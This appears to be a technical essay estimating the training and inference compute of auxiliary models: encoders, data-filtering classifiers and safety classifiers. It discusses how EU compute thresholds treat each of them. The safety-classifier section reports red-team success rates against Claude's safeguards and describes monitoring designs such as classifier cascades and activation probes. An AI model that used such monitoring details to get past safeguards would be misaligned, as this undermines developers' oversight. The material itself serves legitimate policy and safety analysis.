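Speech encoders often learn from recordings with transcripts. The encoder turns a recording into vectors, a decoder writes a transcript from them, and training adjusts both to reduce errors in the transcript. Developers can also start without transcripts. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech recognition model whose encoder first learned to predict numerical codes for random stretches of sound that had been hidden from it. A fixed random calculation produced the codes, so this stage needed no trained teacher model. The team then trained the encoder with a decoder on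 transcribed speech, and discarded the decoder afterward.

### Adapters and cross-attention

The developer next has to connect the encoder to the language model. One way is to use an adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors, so that the language model can process them along with the text. Another way is to insert cross-attention layers into the language model. Text tokens take in information from the encoder's vectors through these layers, and the encoder's vectors never pass through the model's original layers.

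Developers often freeze one part of a model while training another, which reduces the compute for the frozen part. A frozen language model between a trainable encoder and the output takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, because gradients still have to pass back through it to reach the encoder. A frozen encoder at the front takes only 2.

### Llama 3's image encoder

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) discloses enough to estimate an encoder's training compute, though Llama 3 is now old. Meta trained an image encoder with 630 million parameters on 2.5 billion image-text pairs for five epochs, so it processed 12.5 billion images, each divided into 16 × 16 = 256 patches.

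- 6 × 6.3 × 10^8 × 256 × 1.25 × 10^10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 0.03% of the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the language model. It excludes any text tower, whose size Meta doesn't report.

Meta then added layers that brought the encoder to 850 million parameters, and connected it to the language model through cross-attention layers with about 100 billion parameters. It trained the combined model on about 6 billion image-text pairs. Meta froze the language model to protect its performance on text, but kept updating the encoder because this improved results, especially for reading text in images. Images now had a higher resolution and averaged 2,308 tokens, compared with 192 for the accompanying text.

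| Part | Sum | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, in training | 6 × 8.5 × 10^8 × 2,308 × 6 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^22 |
| Cross-attention layers, in training | 6 × 10^11 × 192 × 6 × 10^9 | 6.9 × 10^23 |
| Language model, frozen | 4 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 192 × 6 × 10^9 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 2.6 × 10^24 |

These sums assume one pass through the data and that the cross-attention layers process only text tokens. The second assumption makes the estimate slightly too low, because some of those layers' parameters also process image vectors. The total is about 7% of the language model's pretraining compute, and most of it went into running a frozen model forwards and backwards. The total includes the frozen part's compute because Erben and colleagues list updates to partially frozen models among the operations that count.

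This stage could have taken much more compute with an adapter. Passing all 2,308 image tokens through the frozen language model would have taken 4 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 2,308 × 6 × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half of that model's pretraining compute. Developers that use adapters can reduce this by merging neighbouring vectors first. Meta says it chose cross-attention partly because it saves compute when people use the model.

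None of this compute counts toward the total for the released Llama 3.1 405B, because that model handles only text. Meta described the versions with image and speech input as still under development. If Meta had released the image version, the total would have been about 7% higher than reported.

### Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder

Qwen3-Omni, which Alibaba released in 2025, accepts text, images, audio and video. Its predecessor used Whisper, OpenAI's open speech encoder. For the new model, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained an audio encoder with 650 million parameters from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. The encoder's main layers process 12.5 vectors per second of sound, so one pass through the data takes:

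- vectors: 2 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 12.5 = 9 × 10^11
- compute: 6 × 6.5 × 10^8 × 9 × 10^11 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Alibaba does not disclose the number of passes over the training data or the size of the decoder that it trained with the encoder and left out of the final model. The amount of audio is also uncertain. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes its encoder training as identical to Qwen3-Omni's but gives a total of about 40 million hours of audio, which would double the estimate.

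Such a calculation must count the vectors processed inside the encoder, which may differ from the number passed on. Llama 3's 1-billion-parameter speech encoder processes 25 vectors per second of audio, and its adapter then halves the rate. One pass through Meta's 15 million hours of speech therefore takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, but using the adapter's output rate would give half that.

Labelling the audio also took compute. About 80% of Alibaba's data was Chinese and English speech with pseudo-labels, which are transcripts generated by a speech recognition model. Assuming that model was the same size as the encoder, transcribing 16 million hours took about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, a quarter as much as one training pass. EU guidelines would probably count this compute, because the transcripts are synthetic data and Alibaba has apparently not published them.

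To join the parts, Alibaba froze the language model and trained each encoder's adapter, then the encoder itself. It didn't train the encoder and adapter together at this stage, because the encoder might learn to compensate for the frozen model's limitations and become worse at perception. Alibaba doesn't say how much data this stage used. It then trained all the parameters on about 2 trillion tokens, of which 0.77 trillion were audio. The table assumes that the language model had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, as in the earlier example of a reward model's base model.

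| Item | Sum | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder: one pretraining pass | 6 × 6.5 × 10^8 × 9 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^21 |
| Audio encoder: joint training | 6 × 6.5 × 10^8 × 7.7 × 10^11 | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| Language model: joint training | 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| Language model: earlier pretraining | 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^13 | 6.5 × 10^23 |

One pretraining pass for the encoder takes about 0.5% as much compute as the language model, and ten passes would take 5%. This share is larger than Llama 3's because Qwen3-Omni's language model has only 3 billion active parameters. In absolute terms, one pass took less than a third of the compute used for Meta's image encoder.

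### One frozen encoder, or none

Google used the same vision encoder in the versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, released in 2025. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters, which Google fine-tuned on visual assistant tasks and then froze. The encoder produces 4,096 tokens per image, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), so running it takes 2 × 4 × 10^8 × 4,096 ≈ 3.3 × 10^12 FLOP per image. Training it would take three times as much per image. Because a frozen encoder always produces the same vectors for the same image, a developer can calculate them once, store them and train several language models on them.

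Developers disagree about whether to freeze pretrained encoders. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a paper on a model that turns text and images into vectors for search, calls the evidence from multimodal language models mixed. The model performed much better after further training of its vision encoder, which came from Gemma 4.

Some recent models have no vision encoder. In Gemma 4 12B, from 2026, a simple layer converts patches of pixels into vectors, and the language model learns to interpret them. All of the visual training takes place in the main model, so there is no separate encoder training compute to count.

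In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small language models on text and images from the start, with or without a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. They measured how often the models correctly predicted digits in answers about scanned documents when given either the real image or a blank grey one. After 40 billion tokens, a 323-million-parameter model with the encoder scored 62.4% with the blank image and 89.9% with the real one. Without the encoder, the real image added at most 3.4 points at any model size. An untrained copy of the encoder gave no such advantage in an 8-billion-token run, so the benefit came from the encoder's pretraining.

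The 40 billion tokens do not include that pretraining. SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion examples. At an assumed 256 patches per image, training its 400-million-parameter image tower took 6 × 4 × 10^8 × 256 × 4 × 10^10 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the small language model took about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/300 as much. A reported total that left out the encoder's pretraining would therefore omit nearly all the compute used to make the model able to read documents.

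Larger models can acquire this ability without an encoder. Ge and colleagues shuffled the pieces of a document's image and measured how much worse a model then predicted text about the document. The loss rose by 0.53 to 0.76 for Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder, depending on the version and settings. It rose by 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders, and by at most 0.07 for the small models without encoders that Ge and colleagues trained themselves.

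### Why encoders count

The European Commission's guidelines require a provider to count the compute used to produce any weights it combines into a model, including by "integrating pre-existing model weights". The guidelines don't mention encoders by name, but an encoder literally fits this description. The next paragraph, which the Commission introduces as a contrast, exempts auxiliary models such as reward models.

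Erben and colleagues reach the same result for multimodal models, and distinguish three ways to build them:

- If the developer trains the parts separately and joins them, the compute for each part goes into one sum.
- If the developer trains everything together, there is only one training run to count.
- If the developer freezes part of an existing model and trains new parts, the new training also counts, with a lower multiplier for the frozen parameters.

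They reason that any computation that updated parameters in the released model should count, whenever it took place. The Frontier Model Forum's end-to-end test also includes an encoder trained together with the language model.

Elsewhere in the study, however, Erben and colleagues recommend that models built from pre-existing parameters be assigned the compute of their largest component instead of the sum, because such models mostly reuse abilities that their components already have. Under that rule, an encoder that took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would not be counted when combined with a language model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They admit that developers could use the rule to hide compute. Their argument also fits combinations of similar language models better than it fits encoders, which give a language model an ability it did not have. The Commission's guidelines don't include this exception.

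### Towers and decoders that developers discard

A model trained alongside an encoder is harder to classify. SigLIP 2 trains a text tower with its image tower, but a developer that wants only the image tower leaves the text tower out of its product. The text tower normally has the same architecture as the image tower and takes captions of up to 64 tokens. Training it took about 6 × 4 × 10^8 × 64 × 4 × 10^10 ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter as much as the image tower.

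Erben and colleagues would probably count both towers, since they count both models in full when each one's training depends on the other. Under the EU guidelines, a provider could argue that the text tower is an auxiliary model whose training is exempt. The text tower's forward passes, a third of its compute, might still count, because they supplied the signal that trained the image tower. The same uncertainty applies to the decoder trained with Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder. Whether these parts count hardly matters for a frontier model, since training SigLIP 2's entire text tower used only 0.06% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

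A developer can also use an encoder as a teacher and then discard it. Ge and colleagues mention several encoder-free models trained to match a pretrained encoder's vectors. The EU exempts the training of parent models in distillation, so the encoder's pretraining would probably not count. It would count if the developer copied the encoder's weights into the model.

### Borrowed and shared encoders

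Alibaba built Qwen3-Omni's vision encoder by further training Google's SigLIP 2. Under the EU guidelines, Google's pretraining compute counts toward Qwen3-Omni's total, because the Commission makes no exception for weights from another company. Casper and colleagues' exemption for free, open resources would exclude that compute.

Their exemption can give similar encoders very different totals. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) describes an audio encoder whose developers adapted Whisper to save compute, rather than train from scratch as Alibaba had. Under the exemption, they would report only the compute used for the adaptation, while Alibaba would report all of its encoder's training compute. The EU rule treats the two encoders alike, but it requires a provider to estimate another company's compute. A rough estimate is enough for a frontier model. If SigLIP 2's image tower had taken three times the compute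 estimated above, the error would be 0.5% of the EU threshold, far below the permitted 30%.

A borrowed encoder can itself contain layers from a pretrained language model. Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR's encoder, for example, has some layers initialised from a Qwen3 language model. If a developer joins such an encoder to the same language model, the total already includes that pretraining, which should be counted only once. If the developer uses a different language model, the total would include two pretraining runs. The extra run could take more compute than the encoder's own training, since even the 600-million-parameter language model in the Commission's examples took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

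The EU guidelines don't let a provider divide an encoder's training compute among the models that share it. Three versions of Gemma 3 share an encoder, and each contains all of its weights, so each version's total includes all of the encoder's training compute. Other developers can also reuse an encoder. For example, *OmniCodec* (2026) describes an audio compression model that uses Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder.

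Counting an encoder's full training compute affects small models most. Assuming that the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 each trained on 10 trillion tokens, and that their encoder took as much compute as SigLIP 2's image tower, the encoder would add about 10% to the smaller model's total and 1.5% to the larger one's. Such an encoder could also bring a model's total above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. For example, it would raise the total for a language model that took 8 × 10^22 FLOP to 1.05 × 10^23.

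## Data-filtering classifiers: FineWeb-Edu and Essential-Web

A data-filtering classifier selects the documents the main model trains on. Unlike an encoder's weights, its weights don't become part of the main model. Training the classifier takes very little compute. Running it over a web-sized collection takes far more, and preparing its training examples can too.

### Label, train, score

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates back to 2007. Simple rules can remove pages in the wrong language or with many repeated lines, but they can't tell whether a page explains its subject well. A large language model can judge that, but running one over billions of pages would take too much compute. Developers therefore split the work:

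1. A large model labels a sample of documents, for instance with a score for educational value.
2. A small classifier learns to predict those labels.
3. The classifier scores the whole collection, and the developer keeps the documents above a cut-off.

Labelling and scoring only run models, so training the classifier is the only step that updates any parameters.

### FineWeb-Edu

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes two datasets from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens of web text, and FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as educational. Developers still train on this data.

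The FineWeb-Edu team used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They prompted it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. For the classifier, they took an existing encoder that turns a page into a vector, and added a layer that turns the vector into a score. They trained only the new layer, with 20 passes over 410,000 of the labelled pages. FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages that the classifier scores at least 3.

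Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. Penedo and colleagues give no figure for the other steps, so the table's estimates are based on an assumed 1,000 tokens per page, another 500 for Llama's instructions and answer, and an encoder with 110 million parameters. The estimated hours assume 40% utilisation of a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

| Step | Sum | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
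| Labelling | 2 × 7 × 10^10 × (460,000 × 1,500) | 9.7 × 10^19 | 70 (estimate) |
| Training | 2 × 1.1 × 10^8 × (410,000 × 1,000 × 20) | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1 (estimate) |
| Scoring | 2 × 1.1 × 10^8 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 6,000 (reported) |

Scoring accounts for about 97% of the total. The training figure covers only running the frozen encoder on the pages. If the encoder's vectors have 768 numbers, the new layer has fewer than a thousand parameters, and updating them took about 4 × 10^10 FLOP, less than Llama 3 70B uses to process a single token.

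Estimating the compute used for scoring from chip-hours gives 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP (6,000 hours at 40% utilisation), 2.6 times the figure in the table. The two estimates would agree at 15% utilisation, which is plausible because a small model rarely keeps a large chip busy. Even the higher estimate is 0.02% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Designing the dataset took more compute than scoring it. The team used about 80,000 H100-hours to train over 70 small models, which they used to compare ways of extracting, deduplicating and filtering text. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) took more than 20,000 hours on the similar H200. EU guidelines would usually exempt this kind of research.

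### Essential-Web

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes Essential AI's collection of 23.6 billion documents (24 trillion tokens). Each document has labels in twelve categories, such as subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. A developer who wants chemistry texts can select them with a short query instead of training a new classifier.

For Essential-Web, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labelled 104.6 million documents, over 200 times as many as Llama did for FineWeb-Edu. It labelled them twice because the team added categories later. The classifier is a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned on 82 billion tokens of labelled documents. Scoring the collection took 512 AMD MI300X chips about a week, or roughly 90,000 chip-hours.

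Essential AI doesn't report the labelling hours, but it measured a speed of 1.4 documents per second per chip, which gives about 20,800 chip-hours for one pass. Each document took about 1,724 tokens, 933 to read and 791 to write. The instructions were the same every time, so the software could process them once and store the result. The table assumes that both passes took equally long, which probably makes the total slightly too high because the second pass covered fewer categories. The training hours assume 40% utilisation of a peak of 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

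| Step | Sum | FLOP | MI300X-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, two passes | 2 × 2 × 3.2 × 10^10 × (1.046 × 10^8 × 1,724) | 2.3 × 10^22 | 42,000 (estimate) |
| Training | 6 × 5 × 10^8 × 8.2 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 130 (estimate) |
| Scoring | 2 × 5 × 10^8 × (2.36 × 10^10 × 985) | 2.3 × 10^22 | 90,000 (reported) |

Labelling took about as many operations as scoring, though only half as many chip-hours. The team found that it could have trained an equally accurate classifier on fewer labelled documents, totalling 12 billion tokens. At about 985 tokens per document, that is 12 million documents, and labelling only those would have taken about 12% as much compute as scoring.

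At the usual 40% utilisation, 90,000 chip-hours would be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times the figure from counting tokens. A provider that applied a utilisation figure from large training runs to its filtering logs would produce an estimate far outside the EU's 30% margin.

Most of the classifier's speed came from shorter answers. With the original prompt and answer format, the small model was only 3.6 times as fast as the large one. Cutting the answer from 791 tokens to 51 multiplied its speed by another ten, and training it to work without instructions brought the total speedup to 50 times. Labelling the whole collection once with Qwen2.5-32B would have taken 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

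The labels are much more precise than those of a very simple classifier. The team tested how many pages from hand-picked mathematics sites each method could find. The 0.5-billion-parameter model found 97.6% of them while keeping 0.5% of the collection. A fastText classifier, which looks at short sequences of words, found 98.5% but kept 48% of a similar collection. Essential AI calls its fastText classifier a simple baseline, and a better one would narrow the gap. A specialised pipeline can still produce better training data. A model trained on FineMath, which was built with its own mathematics classifier, solved 26.4% of a set of school problems, compared with 21.3% for a model trained on mathematics pages from Essential-Web.

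### When an expensive selector repays its cost

When a developer has a fixed compute budget, filtering data leaves less compute for training. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested when filtering is worth the compute it uses. They studied fine-tuning, where the developer picks examples that suit a particular task, and trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of about 96 million tokens of instructions and answers, chosen at random or by one of four methods, and tested the models on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

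The table compares the compute for each method with the 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP needed to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole pool.

| Method | How it ranks an example | FLOP | Share of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words shared with examples of the task | 10^8 | Almost 0 |
| Embed | Similarity to the task, from a 220-million-parameter encoder | 4.4 × 10^16 | 1% |
| Perplexity | How unexpected a 7-billion-parameter model finds the text | 1.5 × 10^18 | 34% |
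| LESS | Whether learning from it would reduce a 7-billion-parameter model's errors on the task | 8.3 × 10^18 | 184% |

When each method selected the same number of training examples, LESS usually picked the best ones. But training a 7-billion-parameter model on the entire pool would take less compute than selecting from it with LESS. When Yin and Rush counted compute for both selection and training, BM25 and Embed did best for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The two methods that needed more compute, perplexity and LESS, became worthwhile at 70 billion parameters because a 7-billion-parameter model still did the selecting. From fitted curves, they estimate that the main model must be about five times the size of the selector for perplexity to be worthwhile, and about ten times for LESS.

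Reuse also helps LESS, which can do most of its calculations once and apply them to several tasks. On the general knowledge test with a 7-billion-parameter model, it matched the best alternatives when ten tasks shared the compute and outperformed them at twenty. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) proposes a method that jointly chooses how much data to use and which data, within a fixed compute limit.

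Yin and Rush did not test classifiers or pretraining, so their ratios don't transfer directly. In pretraining, a developer may score many more tokens than it keeps. If the classifier has n parameters and the main model N, then:

- scoring compute / training compute = (n / 3N) × (tokens scored / tokens trained on)

FineWeb-Edu keeps about one token in 11.5. If a model trains on the kept tokens once, scoring all the original tokens adds 25% to its training compute at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.6% at 70 billion and 0.1% at 405 billion. This percentage falls as the main model grows, unless the developer also uses a larger classifier.

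### Filtering for safety: Deep Ignorance

Developers can also filter out text they don't want a model to learn from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The team came mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The filter has two stages. The first searches for 6,178 technical terms and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of the collection. This search runs on CPUs and takes so little compute that the team left it out of the count. A classifier then evaluates the remaining documents. It was trained on about 198,000 examples, including scientific papers, versions of those papers that a language model rewrote as lectures, exams or articles, and web pages that Llama 3.3 70B labelled.

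| Step | FLOP | Share of the filter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 × 10^19 | 17% |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.3 × 10^20 | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10^18 | 2% |
| Scoring documents | 7.7 × 10^19 | 29% |
| Total | 2.6 × 10^20 | |

The total is 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP used to train the main model. The paper's main text attributes this share to the classifier stage alone, but the itemised figures show that it covers everything in the table. The training figure includes calculations that the software repeated to save memory, and EU guidelines exempt these repeated calculations. The standard formula gives 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for training, which raises the filter's share to 1.2%.

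Unlike in FineWeb-Edu, preparing the examples took more compute than scoring (more than twice as much), because the keyword search greatly reduced the amount of text the classifier had to score. O'Brien and colleagues expect the share to fall for larger models.

This filter lowered the average score on two tests of hazardous biological knowledge from 39.7% to 30.5%, while the average on general tests rose slightly. Filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, though they could still use such information when it appeared in a prompt.

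A filter of this kind makes total compute a worse guide to specific risks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures the effect as the compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to perform equally badly in the removed field. The filtered models gained less in that field from added training compute, so they fell further behind unfiltered models as compute grew.

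### Whether the filter's compute counts

The EU appears to exempt the classifier's training, but hasn't settled whether running the classifier counts. A provider could treat the labels as part of the classifier's training, which is exempt, or as private synthetic data, which counts. The first reading fits better because the main model never trains on the labels. This choice matters more than the exemption for training the classifier, since labelling took almost a hundred times as much compute as that training for Essential-Web.

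The argument for counting the scoring run is that good filtering can replace training compute. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu and on Matrix, another open dataset. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% after 38 billion tokens, while the Matrix model needed about 300 billion. Training on the extra 262 billion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly less than scoring FineWeb took. A larger model that saved as many tokens would save more compute, and the dataset would not need to be scored again. If a compute threshold ignores filtering, a developer can stay below it by training on fewer, better tokens.

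However, counting the filter's compute does little to fix this. For a 405-billion-parameter model, it would raise the reported total by about 0.1%, even if better data had saved several times the training compute. A filter's benefit depends much more on which data it selects than on how much compute it uses.

The two questions that Erben and colleagues ask also suggest leaving out the scoring run, because it doesn't update the main model and the scores would be the same whichever model trained on the data.

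The case for exempting safety filters is stronger, because a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* is meant to remove capabilities rather than enhance them. Even Casper and colleagues, who would count all development spending, would exempt it. A developer that used one classifier both to select for quality and to remove dangerous text would have to decide how to divide the classifier's compute between the two uses.

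### One dataset, many models

FineWeb-Edu is free to download, and its users include the developers of the language model *EngGPT2* (2026), which was also trained on FineMath. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a dataset made by filtering FineWeb further. A single scoring run can also produce more than one dataset. Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 gives a version of FineWeb-Edu with 5.4 trillion tokens from the same scores. Essential AI expects its 90,000 chip-hours to benefit many later projects.

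Such compute is hard to assign to individual models. Including the full scoring run in every model's total would count it many times, as with a shared teacher model. Dividing the compute among all users would require knowing how many there are, and each new user would change the totals of models already released. Assigning it all to the first user would be arbitrary.

It is sensible to leave out the compute used to produce a public dataset, as Casper and colleagues would, because anyone can use the data. The EU's exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data does not literally cover human-written web pages, but the same reasoning applies.

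The argument is weaker for a private dataset, because the company knows which of its models trained on the data and can read the chip-hours from its own logs. If the scoring run counts, the company should include it in full for each of those models, as it would for a shared encoder, because each model benefits from the whole run. Two companies with equally good data would then report different totals if only one had built its own dataset, but at the scale of FineWeb-Edu or Essential-Web the difference would be less than 0.3% of the EU's threshold.

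Private filters may be larger than the documented ones, which come from open projects. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat data curation as a trade secret, though they believe Meta filtered Llama 3's data with a similar method. If a frontier developer scored 100 trillion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter classifier (both invented numbers), it would use 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 14% of the EU's threshold, and would need to know whether to count that compute.

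## Safety classifiers: Constitutional Classifiers

A safety classifier checks exchanges with a released model. If it labels one harmful, the system refuses the request or stops the answer partway. Developers train the classifier once or a few times, then run it on live traffic for as long as the product is available, so running it soon takes more compute than training it.

Safety classifiers and safety reward models both assess whether answers are harmful, but only reward models change the main model's weights, through the scores they give during reinforcement learning. One network could do both jobs, so the distinction depends more on how a developer uses the network than on how the developer built it.

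Developers often use both safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Anthropic's Claude on a sample of prompts from people paid to get past its safeguards. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a version without safety training and 14% against a version with it. Adding two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

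### How Anthropic trained the classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers learn mostly from synthetic data:

1. The team writes a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes harmful and harmless content. The version for chemical weapons lists the purification of restricted chemicals as harmful and high-school chemistry as harmless.
2. A language model trained only to be helpful writes prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
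3. Another model removes any refusals.
4. The team multiplies the examples by translating, rephrasing and otherwise varying them.
5. It adds harmless prompts and answers, some of them collected from contractors.

The prompt classifier reads the whole prompt and gives its verdict as text, using next-token prediction. The answer classifier has a new final layer, like that of a scalar reward model, which outputs a score after every token so that the system can stop an answer before it is complete.

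Anthropic fine-tuned its first prototype classifier from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model it guarded. A classifier of that size takes about as much compute to process an exchange as the main model does. The prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the improved version, Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, starting from a checkpoint taken before any fine-tuning. This worked better than starting from the finished Haiku, probably because the finished model had already learned a different standard for what counts as harmful.

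Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of the system for security reasons, and Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models. As an illustration, if each of the two classifiers had 20 billion parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens, training both would take 2 × 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Producing the training examples could take more compute than training the classifier on them. If the model that writes them has ten times as many parameters as the classifier, writing each token takes 20 FLOP per classifier parameter, compared with 6 for training on it once. Filtering and rephrasing the examples add model calls. As with the labels for a data-filtering classifier, a provider could reasonably treat this compute as part of the classifier's training, which the EU exempts.

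### The compute for running them

The improved version added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an increase in compute costs, but Sharma and colleagues estimated it from what Anthropic charges customers per token. Prices are only a rough guide to FLOP, because they also reflect profit margins and how efficiently the chips run.

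The estimate uses 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The prompt classifier therefore processed about 32 times as many tokens as the answer classifier and accounted for nearly all of the overhead.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic developed in three steps. The first step was to replace the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt. This improved protection but used 50% more compute.

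The team then put a smaller classifier in front, which reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second on the same traffic. For every 100 units of compute that the second would need to read all traffic, the pair uses 33 + 10 = 43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any further large reduction had to come from there.

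In the third step, Anthropic replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations.

| System | Starting point | Compute relative to the older system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller internal model | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 150% | 0.038% |
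| Two stages | A small internal model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The compute percentages compare the systems with one another, not with the model they guard. Multiplying 3.5% by the original 23.7% suggests an overhead of about 0.8% of the guarded model's compute. This estimate is rough because the older system in the table differs from the one in the 2025 paper, and the guarded models differ too. But *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, cites a similar Anthropic estimate of roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

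Testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in the final system (0.005 per thousand attempts) than in the older one (0.019), so the saving did not come from weaker protection. However, the final system's figure is based on a single discovery.

### Classifiers that reuse the main model's activations

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

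- probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a holds the activations, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. A probe on all its layers has about 188,000 weights and takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion FLOP per token, over 20,000 times as much.

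In Anthropic's system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that an earlier system of this kind kept most of the larger classifier's performance with little more compute than the probe uses.

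Reusing activations also saves memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes with separate guard models that run before the main model. The setups with probes needed 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes, close to what the main model uses alone, while those with separate guards needed 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes.

Updating a probe's weights takes almost no compute, but the developer must first obtain the activations. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recalculate them during training than to store and reload them. Suppose, for illustration, that the main model has 100 billion active parameters and the probe learns from a billion tokens:

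- running the main model: 2 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP
- updating the probe: 6 × 188,000 × 10^9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP

Nearly all the compute goes into running the main model, though the total is 0.002% of the EU's threshold. Training several probes on the same activations adds almost no compute. For one probe, Anthropic also labeled the examples with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which took more compute. This step was optional, since the labels from the original synthetic data worked about as well.

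A probe cannot work without its main model, because its weights apply to that model's activations. A developer can place the same Haiku classifier beside several models, but has to train a new probe for each one. The probe's base model is the main model, whose training compute is already in the total.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

Anthropic's constitution shapes the training data, so changing the rules usually means generating new examples and training again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, instead takes a developer's written policy as input each time it runs and reasons about whether the content breaks it. Developers can therefore change the policy without retraining the model, but each check takes more compute.

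OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes the two versions as fine-tuned copies of the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, so most of their training compute probably went into training the base models. Because OpenAI released the two versions, they are also main models, and under the EU's rule on existing weights their compute totals include the training of gpt-oss.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that the models can be slow and compute-intensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform them. On ToxicChat, a public test of chat messages, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 75.9% to 79.9%. The larger version scored 79.3%, so the extra size did not help on this test.

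OpenAI uses an internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, to review content in its own products. In areas such as biology, it reviews only the content that small classifiers have flagged as relevant. Even so, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of "total compute" in some launches.

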